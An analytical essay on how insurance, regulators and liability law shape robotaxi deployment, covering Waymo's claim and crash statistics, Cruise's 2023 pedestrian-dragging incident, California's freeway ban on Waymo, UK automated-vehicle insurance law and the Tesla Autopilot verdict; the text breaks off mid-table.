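Arizona requires insurance of only $25,000 per injured person, barely more than the average US injury claim of $24,281, and a serious injury can cost many times as much. A pedestrian badly injured by a Waymo in Phoenix would depend on Alphabet's ability to pay. Alphabet could pay the damages from any ordinary crash, so the usual argument for compulsory insurance, that whoever is liable may be unable to pay, hardly applies to Waymo. It would apply to a small start-up, which could operate in Arizona with the same $25,000 of insurance.

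Some states require more insurance for testing automated vehicles than for running them commercially. New Hampshire requires $5 million for testing but only the ordinary car minimums for deployment. According to Smith, Nevada requires $5 million for testing and $1.5 million for a company running a robotaxi network, although IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) lists $5 million for deployment there too. Massachusetts, which allows only testing, requires a $10 million "umbrella" policy on top of other cover. Legislators may reasonably regard untested vehicles as more dangerous, but a commercial fleet drives many more miles and so has more chances to cause a very large loss.

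Many states also let a company meet the requirement without buying a policy. It can self-insure, leave a deposit with the state, or provide a surety bond, in which a third party guarantees the debt. In those states a company as rich as Alphabet can put robotaxis on the road even if every insurer refuses to cover them.

### Who insures Waymo

The first insurance that Waymo publicised was for its passengers. In December 2017 it made an agreement with Trov, a start-up whose app let people switch insurance on and off for cameras and other belongings. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that an affiliate of Munich Re, a large reinsurer whose venture capital arm had invested in Trov, would underwrite the policies. They would pay for lost property, interrupted trips and medical expenses. They were not liability insurance, so they did not cover pedestrians or other drivers injured by the car.

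Much less is public about the liability cover for Waymo's US fleet. Waymo does not appear to have disclosed who provides it, what it costs, how much it would pay, or how much of each loss Waymo bears itself. Swiss Re, another large reinsurer, has studied Waymo's claims, and the president of Apollo ibott, a group of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, praised the research in Waymo's announcement. This doesn't mean that either insures Waymo.

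These terms matter for judging the insurer's influence. An outside insurer that paid from the first dollar would have a strong reason to examine Waymo's software and operations. But if Waymo paid the first $5 million of every claim, the insurer would have little money at stake in ordinary crashes, and so little reason to try to prevent them. What Waymo has published is consistent with either arrangement.

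Waymo has disclosed more about its insurance in Europe. On September 16, 2026, it announced a partnership with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz. They will develop cover including fleet insurance, general liability and product liability (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*). Buying fleet and product liability cover from one insurer could avoid a dispute between two insurers over whether bad driving or a software defect caused a crash.

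PYMNTS reported that Allianz would cover the launches in London and Munich. Browning described Germany as the starting point and said other European markets might follow. n-tv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026) also linked the partnership to Germany and reported that Waymo was working on a launch in Munich and probably Berlin.

Herger (2026), in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, reports that the partners also plan joint research with the Allianz Center for Technology on crash analysis, safety modelling and risk evaluation. Allianz has some experience from automated vehicle trials in Hamburg, for which it did research and risk assessment, according to its *Why Your Next Car Won’t Drive Itself*, published that July. The same publication explains that fleets are easier to test than private cars because a fleet can stay within a limited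 area, while a private car has to cope with any situation anywhere. Herger's summary of the partnership does not mention any safety standard that Waymo must meet to be covered.

### Comparing insurance claims

Companies that run automated vehicles have had to report even trivial scrapes to regulators, while human drivers often report nothing. *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers*, a study by Swiss Re and Waymo (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues), identified the lack of a fair comparison as the main obstacle to finding out which kind of driver was safer. The study therefore compared liability claims, because people who want compensation can claim against either kind.

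Waymo (2023) announced the first results that September. Its cars had driven 3.8 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, and had no injury claims. At the human claim rate implied by the later study, one would expect about 3.9 claims over that distance. The probability of having none by luck is:

e^(−3.9) ≈ 2%

So even this small sample was reasonable evidence that Waymo had fewer injury claims than human drivers, though it could not show how many fewer.

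The second study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its human benchmark came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. The table shows the counts from Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), with claim rates and rough 95% ranges calculated from them.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% range) |
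|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 | 3.08 | 88% (78–95%) |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 92% (72–99%) |

The range for injuries is wide because it rests on only two claims. If claims arrive at random, two claims could easily come from a fleet whose true average over that distance was as low as 0.24 or as high as 7.2. Treating the 26 expected claims as exact, the reduction could be as small as:

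1 − 7.2 ÷ 26 ≈ 72%

or as large as:

1 − 0.24 ÷ 26 ≈ 99%

Even the bottom of that range is a far larger improvement than any driver assistance system has achieved.

Waymo also had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of newer cars, from the 2018–21 model years, many of which have automatic braking and similar features. Those percentages imply that drivers of newer cars would have had about 64 property claims and 20 injury claims, fewer than the 78 and 26 for drivers in general.

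Waymo had an interest in the result, and co-author Tilia Gode is its head of risk and insurance. Swiss Re provided the human benchmark, which should have made it harder for Waymo to choose a flattering one, but Swiss Re has an interest too. Ali Shahkarami, one of its executives, said insurance data could "provide the framework needed to support widespread adoption" of the technology. These interests do not make the counts wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check them without access to Waymo's claims files.

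Both injury claims were still open when the study came out. Either could have closed without a payment, and people injured in the period it covered could still have made claims, since injury claims often arrive late. Two more claims would have lowered the estimated reduction from 92% to 85%, but it would take many more to reverse the conclusion.

The bigger limitation is that liability claims mostly cover crashes that somebody blames on Waymo. If a robotaxi brakes sharply for no good reason and the car behind hits it, the claim will usually go to the other driver's insurer. Gode told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some claims for reasons other than responsibility. Waymo's cameras may also help it defeat weak claims that a human driver would have trouble disproving. But people may be more willing to claim against an Alphabet company than against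 an individual driver.

### Comparing crashes

IIHS, which car insurers fund, counted crashes regardless of who caused them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

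Many of these crashes were too minor for a human driver to have reported. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the robotaxi's expensive sensors and the company's name on its side. They kept both clear and doubtful cases, which left 64 crashes involving Waymo's cars operating without a driver.

Over about 50 million miles, this came to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60–75%.

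| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Austin's 3% increase is weak evidence that the city is an exception, because Waymo had two crashes there against 1.9 expected at the human rate. One fewer crash would have made it a 48% reduction.

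Waymo drove 16 million miles in San Francisco, but its advantage over human drivers there was only half as large as in Phoenix. The comparison may understate Waymo's advantage. Its cars mostly stayed in the city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas, where driving may be easier. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also jumped by 29% in 2024, possibly because of a data error, and this lowered the human crash rate.

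The Phoenix comparison may be too favorable to Waymo. Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so Phoenix's figures for human drivers probably include more minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for this.

Adjusting for where the miles were driven barely changes the overall 68% reduction. Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently among the four areas, and Waymo did about a third of its driving in San Francisco, where the human crash rate is lowest. At each area's human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

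The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count matters much more. They discarded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor. If they had counted them all, Waymo's crash rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's count would match the 192 expected crashes if they had wrongly discarded 128 of the 308, or 42%.

Their records suggest that they were not that far off. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in 16% of the incidents judged too minor, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of those judged serious enough. Applying these percentages to Waymo's incidents gives a rough alternative count of crashes that involved the police:

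308 × 0.16 + 39 × 0.42 + 25 × 0.68 ≈ 83

This would still be 57% below the 192 expected from human drivers. The exact size of Waymo's advantage is uncertain, but it would still have one if a few debatable decisions had gone the other way.

The study also shows no sign that Waymo avoids blame by braking sharply and causing other drivers to hit its cars. Two-vehicle crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car were 40% less common than the equivalent crashes for human drivers, though that estimate rests on 13 crashes, so the true difference could be close to zero.

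The two studies also agree better than their headline figures suggest. Teoh and colleagues thought that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main cause of 10 of the 64 crashes. If human drivers are to blame for about half of the crashes they have, they would have caused about 96 of the 192. On that basis, Waymo's reduction in crashes for which it was responsible is:

1 − 10 ÷ 96 ≈ 90%

That is very close to the 88% reduction in property damage claims.

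### What remains hard to price

Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but this exaggerates how much better it drives. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be injured, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Liability claims are less affected, because a driver who causes a crash normally cannot claim for their own injuries on their own liability insurance. Having fewer people in cars still improves safety, unless empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

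The IIHS comparison excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years, so it provides no evidence about safety there. Waymo later began driverless freeway rides but has since suspended them. The comparison also uses an average for human drivers that includes drunk and distracted ones, so Waymo could beat that average and still drive less safely than a sober, attentive person.

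Nor can it show whether Waymo prevents deaths. None of the companies reported a fatal crash in the study period, but human drivers had only one fatal crash for every 45 million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, one would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes at the human rate. The probability of having none by luck is:

e^(−1.1) ≈ 33%

Waymo would have had to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of fatal crashes was lower than that of human drivers.

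Insurers have to price how much crashes cost as well as how often they happen, and NAMIC's call for better claims data in July 2026, which Washington reported, covered both. The two Swiss Re injury claims say almost nothing about the average cost of an injury claim against Waymo. A rough calculation shows why that matters. At the average US claim costs of $6,015 for property damage and $24,281 for injuries, the claims over 25.3 million miles would cost:

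Human drivers: 78 × $6,015 + 26 × $24,281 ≈ $1.1 million

Waymo: 9 × $6,015 + 2 × $24,281 ≈ $0.1 million

That is about 4.3 cents a mile for human drivers and 0.4 cents for Waymo. But one extra $1 million award against Waymo would cancel the entire saving. Household policies often have low limits, which hold down the average claim against a human driver, and someone suing Waymo can hope to collect far more. Insurers can therefore accept that Waymo crashes less often and still hesitate to charge it 90% less.

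Even less data is available for other operators. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers counted 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise, then owned by General Motors, but could not calculate a rate without its mileage. An insurer could make cover conditional on an operator disclosing its mileage, which federal regulators do not require. Others would benefit only if the insurer published the figures.

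Waymo's own record also becomes outdated quickly. The IIHS data stop at the end of 2024, about 19 months before the study came out, and Waymo has since changed its software and entered new cities. IIHS president David Harkey said the present data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a ...". Teoh and colleagues considered their method unsustainable because researchers cannot keep reading every description as the number of incidents grows.

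### Did the insurers come first?

In the United States, the public evidence from insurers came after Waymo's expansion. If insurers had controlled that expansion, one would expect their evidence or terms to have come first.

| Date | Waymo's expansion | Insurers' evidence or terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | | Trov agrees to provide passenger cover |
| 2020 | Public driverless service in Phoenix | |
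| 2022–23 | Service in San Francisco, then Los Angeles | |
| September 2023 | | First Swiss Re study, 3.8 million miles |
| 2024 | Limited operation in Austin | Second Swiss Re study, 25.3 million miles |
| October 2025 | Plans for London | |
| July 2026 | | IIHS study, 50 million miles |
| August 2026 | Plans for Munich | |
| September 2026 | | Allianz partnership |

Some of this delay was unavoidable, because a new kind of driver has no claims history until it drives. Even with no injury claims, Waymo would have needed about 2.9 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of injury claims was lower than human drivers'. But an insurer could have influenced the pace by covering a few cars at first and more as the results came in. Waymo's insurer may have done this, though no public account describes it.

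The Swiss Re studies may have helped Waymo grow by reassuring regulators and the public. The first study appeared in September 2023, and Waymo's driverless mileage in the four areas rose from about 9 million miles that year to 40 million in 2024. But Waymo was already expanding rapidly before insurers had published anything about its claims. Its mileage had risen from half a million miles in 2022 to the 9 million in 2023.

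In Europe, the insurer became involved earlier, but still after Waymo had chosen where to operate. Waymo (2025) announced its London service in October 2025, and Insurance Journal reported that cars were already on their way there for testing with safety drivers. The Allianz partnership came 11 months later. The London test cars were presumably insured in the meantime, since British law requires cover on public roads.

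Munich gives Allianz a better chance to influence the service. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) announced the launch only three weeks before the partnership, and Waymo does not expect to carry the public until late 2027. Before then, it plans to map the streets and test with trained specialists behind the wheel. Germany also requires motor insurance, so Waymo probably needs an outside insurer more there than in US states that accept self-insurance.

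That gives Allianz more than a year to ask for changes before the cars carry passengers. But rival insurers might offer easier terms to a customer with Waymo's safety record, which weakens Allianz's bargaining position. Allianz will have to rely heavily on Waymo's own data to set the price, since no other major robotaxi company publishes the mileage needed for a comparison.

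## Who stopped robotaxis after something went wrong

If an insurer could keep robotaxis off the road, it would have the most reason to do so after a serious failure. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, suspended Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 and barred Waymo's from freeways in 2026. No insurer played a visible part in either decision.

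### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, had run a driverless service in San Francisco since September 2021. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the crash as a side collision and started to pull the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

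The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the most detailed account, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), another robotaxi regulator. At 3:45 the next morning, Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved forward again after the crash. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators later that day.

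Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video and answer whatever they asked. At the meeting with NHTSA, Wood's home internet connection kept failing, so the officials did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise met the DMV an hour later. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) stated that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the whole video, or tried to, over a poor connection. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging at that meeting either. At a meeting that afternoon with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, the connection worked, and the officials asked about the car moving with the woman underneath.

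Cruise's executives were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident. Its press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior members of the team knew it had moved. Safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a software fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify grounding them. By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. An insurer that looked only at average claims might well have agreed.

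| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 3, 2023 | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video but leaves the dragging out of its written report |
| October 6 | Forbes reports the dragging |
| October 10 | Cruise's second report to NHTSA also omits it |
| October 13 | The DMV receives the full video |
| October 16 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 24 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
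| October 27 | Cruise tells NHTSA it is pausing driverless operations everywhere |
| November 2 | Cruise files a recall covering 950 driving systems |
| November 3 | Cruise's third report to NHTSA describes the dragging |
| December 1 | The CPUC orders Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report with NHTSA |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |

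The city's officials knew about the dragging on October 3, but they did not issue Cruise's permits. NHTSA had the full video the same afternoon, but its investigations have several stages before it decides whether to seek a recall. The DMV could stop the cars immediately, even if Cruise asked for a hearing, but it had to learn about the dragging from another agency. Cruise believed its type of permit did not require it to send the DMV a written description of the crash, so the department had depended on the meeting to learn what had happened.

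The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. It objected to what the car had done and to what Cruise had failed to disclose. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and said Cruise would have to satisfy the department before getting its permits back.

The fines were small by comparison. In January 2024 Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case. That November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, although Quinn Emanuel had said the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant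 to mislead regulators. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on conditions including a safety compliance programme and annual progress reports.

Cruise also settled with the injured woman, and an insurer may have paid part of the settlement. When GM ended its funding, Cruise's driverless permits had been suspended for more than a year. GM could close the business because it was funding it, which gave GM more power over Cruise than any ordinary insurer would have had.

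### Looking for an insurer

Insurance comes up once in Quinn Emanuel's account of Cruise's dealings with officials, in a footnote. According to that footnote, the paralegal who drafted the first NHTSA report also sent the DMV an SR-1, a form that gives the insurance details for a crash but does not describe the crash.

Insurers may still have been involved. Quinn Emanuel was investigating what Cruise told the government, so it had little reason to discuss underwriting. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also pointed out that the firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. If GM was self-insuring Cruise's cars, the people who managed that risk may have worked at GM, and the report would not show what they did.

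GM intervened once in favor of disclosure. It urged Cruise's chief legal officer to review what Cruise had told NHTSA, and according to Cruise's report, that pressure led the company to mention the dragging in its November filing. A company with money at stake therefore improved Cruise's conduct, as the theory of regulation by insurance would predict. But the filing came ten days after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, and GM may have been more worried about regulators than about the cost of claims.

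A parent company that self-insures has a reason to prevent crashes because it pays for them, but as the owner it also has a reason to keep the cars running. An outside insurer would lose much less from a shutdown, though it might still have preferred that Cruise say little in public, since publicity about the dragging could increase the damages the insurer had to pay.

### Waymo on the freeways

The DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones, where they could have hit workers. The ban did not follow an injury.

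The problem was already known by May 2026. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the DMV cited similar incidents on May 18, after which it had imposed an earlier restriction and Waymo had taken corrective steps. Waymo paused freeway rides that month. In June it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because their software might take them into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past signs closing the ramp (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo described more than a dozen such incidents in its recall filing and resumed freeway rides later in the year.

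On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives these dates. On November 11, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported this when the order became public six days later.

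This time the DMV did not have to rely on Waymo for the facts, because state highway patrol officers had seen the Interstate 280 incident and a passing driver's video of it had spread widely. The department responded to the Route 101 incident after six days, almost six months after the May incidents. The DMV imposed the ban despite Waymo's good overall safety record because it was concerned with a particular fault that earlier fixes had not corrected.

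Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. An insurer could have asked for this in private, but Waymo's own exposure to damages is a simpler explanation. If a Waymo had hit a road worker in Phoenix the following week, the worker's lawyers could have cited California's finding. A company that expects to pay damages has reason to stop in those circumstances whether or not it has an insurer.

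Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix when it announced the recall. The other concerned police officers and other people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

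NHTSA is also investigating a software update from late 2025 meant to make Waymo's cars wait for stopped school buses. The cars have passed stopped school buses many times, mostly after Waymo said the fix was in place. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not said when it will decide.

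### Could an insurer have acted sooner?

An insurer normally reconsiders a customer when the policy comes up for renewal, often once a year. If the renewal date is equally likely to fall on any day, the chance that it falls between the first warning and the DMV's order is:

Cruise, 22 days: 22 ÷ 365 ≈ 6%

Waymo, 177 days from May 18: 177 ÷ 365 ≈ 48%

An insurer that waited for renewal would therefore almost certainly have acted too late in Cruise's case. If Waymo had an outside insurer, that insurer had about an even chance of renegotiating while the construction-zone problem was unresolved.

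Insurers can sometimes cancel a policy early, but they usually have to give notice. If Cruise's insurer had given 30 days' notice on October 3, cover would have ended on November 2, nine days after the suspension. Even then, cancelling would have stopped the cars only if Cruise could not replace the $5 million of cover that California requires. GM could easily have afforded that amount if the state accepted GM's own money in place of a policy.

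A fleet insurer could avoid these delays by writing a faster remedy into the contract. For example, coverage for freeway driving could stop the day after a car enters a closed construction zone and resume once an independent engineer has checked the fix. To enforce this, the insurer would need the right to see the car's video and driving records directly. An insurer that relied on Cruise's own account of its crash could have been misled, as regulators were.

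An insurer would also have to study incidents that cost it nothing. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not normally have led to injury or damage claims. An insurer that waited for claims would have had no warning of the danger to road workers, which it could have recognised by studying near misses.

Defenders of insurance can reply that its main influence comes before launch, when an insurer can privately refuse cover or insist on more testing. Insurance contracts are usually confidential, and outsiders would rarely hear about a launch that an insurer prevented, so a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that insurers did nothing.

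The most persuasive evidence that this happened would be an insurer's letter from before a launch, demanding a particular test or excluding certain roads, along with company plans that changed as a result. A record of an operator postponing its launch in a city because it could not get cover would also help. Insurance details filed with the state, such as Cruise's SR-1, could at least show who was carrying the risk. Researchers could then compare operators that bought outside cover with those that self-insured, to see whether the first group expanded more cautiously or had fewer serious incidents.

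The most useful records on Waymo would be from the months between the May pause and November. If an insurer asked for proof that the construction-zone fix worked before covering freeway rides again, it was acting as forecast, even though the fix later failed. If Waymo returned to freeways without any insurer asking for such proof, the case that insurers had hidden influence would be much weaker.

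## Who pays when the software drives

The law determines whether an insurer pays for a robotaxi's crashes and so has a reason to prevent them. When software is driving, there may be no careless driver for a court to blame. In Britain, a statute requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money. Some carmakers have promised to accept liability. In the United States, injured people have mostly had to sue, and a Florida jury's $243 million verdict against Tesla shows how unpredictable the result can be.

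### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Parliament passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in July 2018. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the government was then aiming for fully self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2021. Without a new rule, someone hit by a self-driving car might have had to prove that its manufacturer had sold a defective product.

The Act makes the car's insurer directly liable instead. The official text of its first part, *Automated vehicles* (2022), limits this rule to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The vehicle must also have been driving itself when the accident happened, meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it. The insurer is liable even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident.

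Suppose a listed car is driving itself through a town when it hits a cyclist. Her losses come to £500,000, and she was 20% to blame because she had no lights. The claim would go like this:

1. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer. She has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.
2. The insurer deducts her share of the blame and owes her £500,000 × 0.8 = £400,000.
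3. A court, an arbitrator or a binding agreement settles the amount. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable to her, such as the manufacturer.
4. The insurer now has to prove what the cyclist would have had to prove. If it shows that a defect caused the crash, it can recover the £400,000. Otherwise it bears the loss.

Unlike ordinary liability insurance, the rule also requires the insurer to pay the person in the driving seat, unless the accident was entirely due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have.

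Insurers can write exclusions for owners who tamper with the software or fail to install an update that they know, or ought to know, is critical to safety. These exclusions apply only to the insured person's own losses. If the car hit the cyclist because its owner had ignored such an update, the insurer would still have to pay her, but could then recover the money from the owner if the policy allowed it. Owners therefore have a financial reason to keep the software up to date, and victims are still compensated when they don't.

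The manufacturer has a financial reason to improve the software only if insurers are likely to pursue it. Suppose the cyclist's insurer has an even chance of proving a defect and would spend £60,000 on engineers and lawyers that it could not get back. On average, suing would gain it:

0.5 × £400,000 − £60,000 = £140,000

An insurer that brought the same lawsuit over a £5,000 dent would lose £57,500 on average. Insurers would so have little reason to pursue small claims one at a time, but they could combine claims that share a cause or agree a standard arrangement with the manufacturer.

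### What the 2024 Act adds

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a regulator in effect gives a vehicle a licence to drive itself. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer, which is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle needs nobody in the driving seat, a licensed operator must also oversee it. Where there is a person in the driving seat, they are immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is on, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Senior managers can commit a crime by misleading the regulator during authorisation, as Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains.

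Lawyers differ on how this affects civil claims. Weightmans' *Waymo's London entry*, written for insurers, states that liability for collisions shifts to the authorised company. But the 2018 rule remains in force, so the victim still claims from the insurer, and the company bears the cost only if the insurer recovers it from the company. Separately, the government can order a company that breaks a regulatory requirement to compensate road users who suffer as a result.

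An insurer will usually need the car's software logs to recover anything, and the company holds those logs. Kennedys' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) notes that the Act allows insurers to receive this information but leaves the details for later. Weightmans found that the law still did not specify how, when or in what format insurers would get it.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. When the 2024 Act passed, the Department for Transport said in *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024) that self-driving vehicles could be on roads within two years. A year later, the UK government (2025) gave a date of the second half of 2027 for the full system, with small pilots in England from spring 2026. The later dates below come from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*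 (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Parliament passes the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act |
| April 2021 | The rule that insurers pay first takes effect |
| May 2024 | Parliament passes the Automated Vehicles Act |
| May 2026 | Rules on passenger permits take effect, and applications open for pilots |
| June–September 2026 | The government consults on how safe an authorised vehicle must be |
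| January 2027 | Limits on marketing terms such as "self-driving" take effect |
| Second half of 2027 | The government expects to begin authorising vehicles under the full system |

The law firm Shoosmiths says the pilot vehicles have to be on the 2018 Act's list until authorisation begins. In late July 2026, the first passenger services had not yet started and were expected later that year. Test cars that a specialist must monitor do not count as driving themselves, so the ordinary rules apply to their crashes. Insurers have had a right to recover from manufacturers since 2021, but there has therefore been very little driving to which it could apply.

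### What carmakers promised

In 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. He made the promise in a Washington speech that also asked for national rules on self-driving cars, according to Volvo Cars' *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving*. The promise was a good way to reassure regulators and buyers, and it would cost Volvo nothing until the company sold a car with such a mode.

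Google and Mercedes made similar promises within days, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes* reported, but theirs applied only if their technology was at fault. That condition could decide who pays if, for example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van and nobody can show that better software would have stopped in time. Taken literally, Volvo's promise covers that crash, while Google and Mercedes could decline to pay.

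Harris argued in *Why You Shouldn't Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents* that all makers of autonomous vehicles would be liable for their mistakes, whatever they promised. If so, the promises from Google and Mercedes added little to existing law. Volvo's promise could have spared victims from having to prove a defect, but only if they could enforce it. A promise made in a speech is much weaker protection than an insurance policy or a term in the contract of sale.

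Mercedes later began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for certain motorway conditions. Such systems make it hard to decide who is "at fault". If the car signals the driver to take over and the driver does not respond for ten seconds, the manufacturer can blame the driver, and the driver can reply that the warning came too late. Under Britain's rule, if a listed car was still driving itself when it crashed, the victim would not have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

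### A jury divides the blame

The most important US case involved Tesla's Autopilot, which was not supposed to replace the driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) describes the crash and the later appeal.

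In *Benavides v. Tesla*, her family and Angulo argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied that Autopilot was never meant to replace an attentive driver. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

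In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides' parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Expert Institute, which supplies expert witnesses. Tesla owed only its share:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million

The other $86.4 million was McGee's responsibility, and very few drivers could pay even a small part of that. Dividing the damages by fault protects a manufacturer from paying for a driver's mistakes, but it can leave the victims with much less than the jury thought they had lost.

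The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which made up 82% of what the company was ordered to pay. Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so they do not depend on what the victims lost. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages.

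The two sides disagree about what to multiply by three. The trial judge used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million, well above the award. Tesla and its supporters would use only Tesla's share, which gives $127.7 million. In its own motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) also argued that Florida law ruled out punitive damages altogether in this case, and that the US Constitution limited them to no more than Tesla's share of the compensation. Its main possible outcomes on appeal, apart from a new trial, are:

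| Appeals court's decision | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the judgment | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
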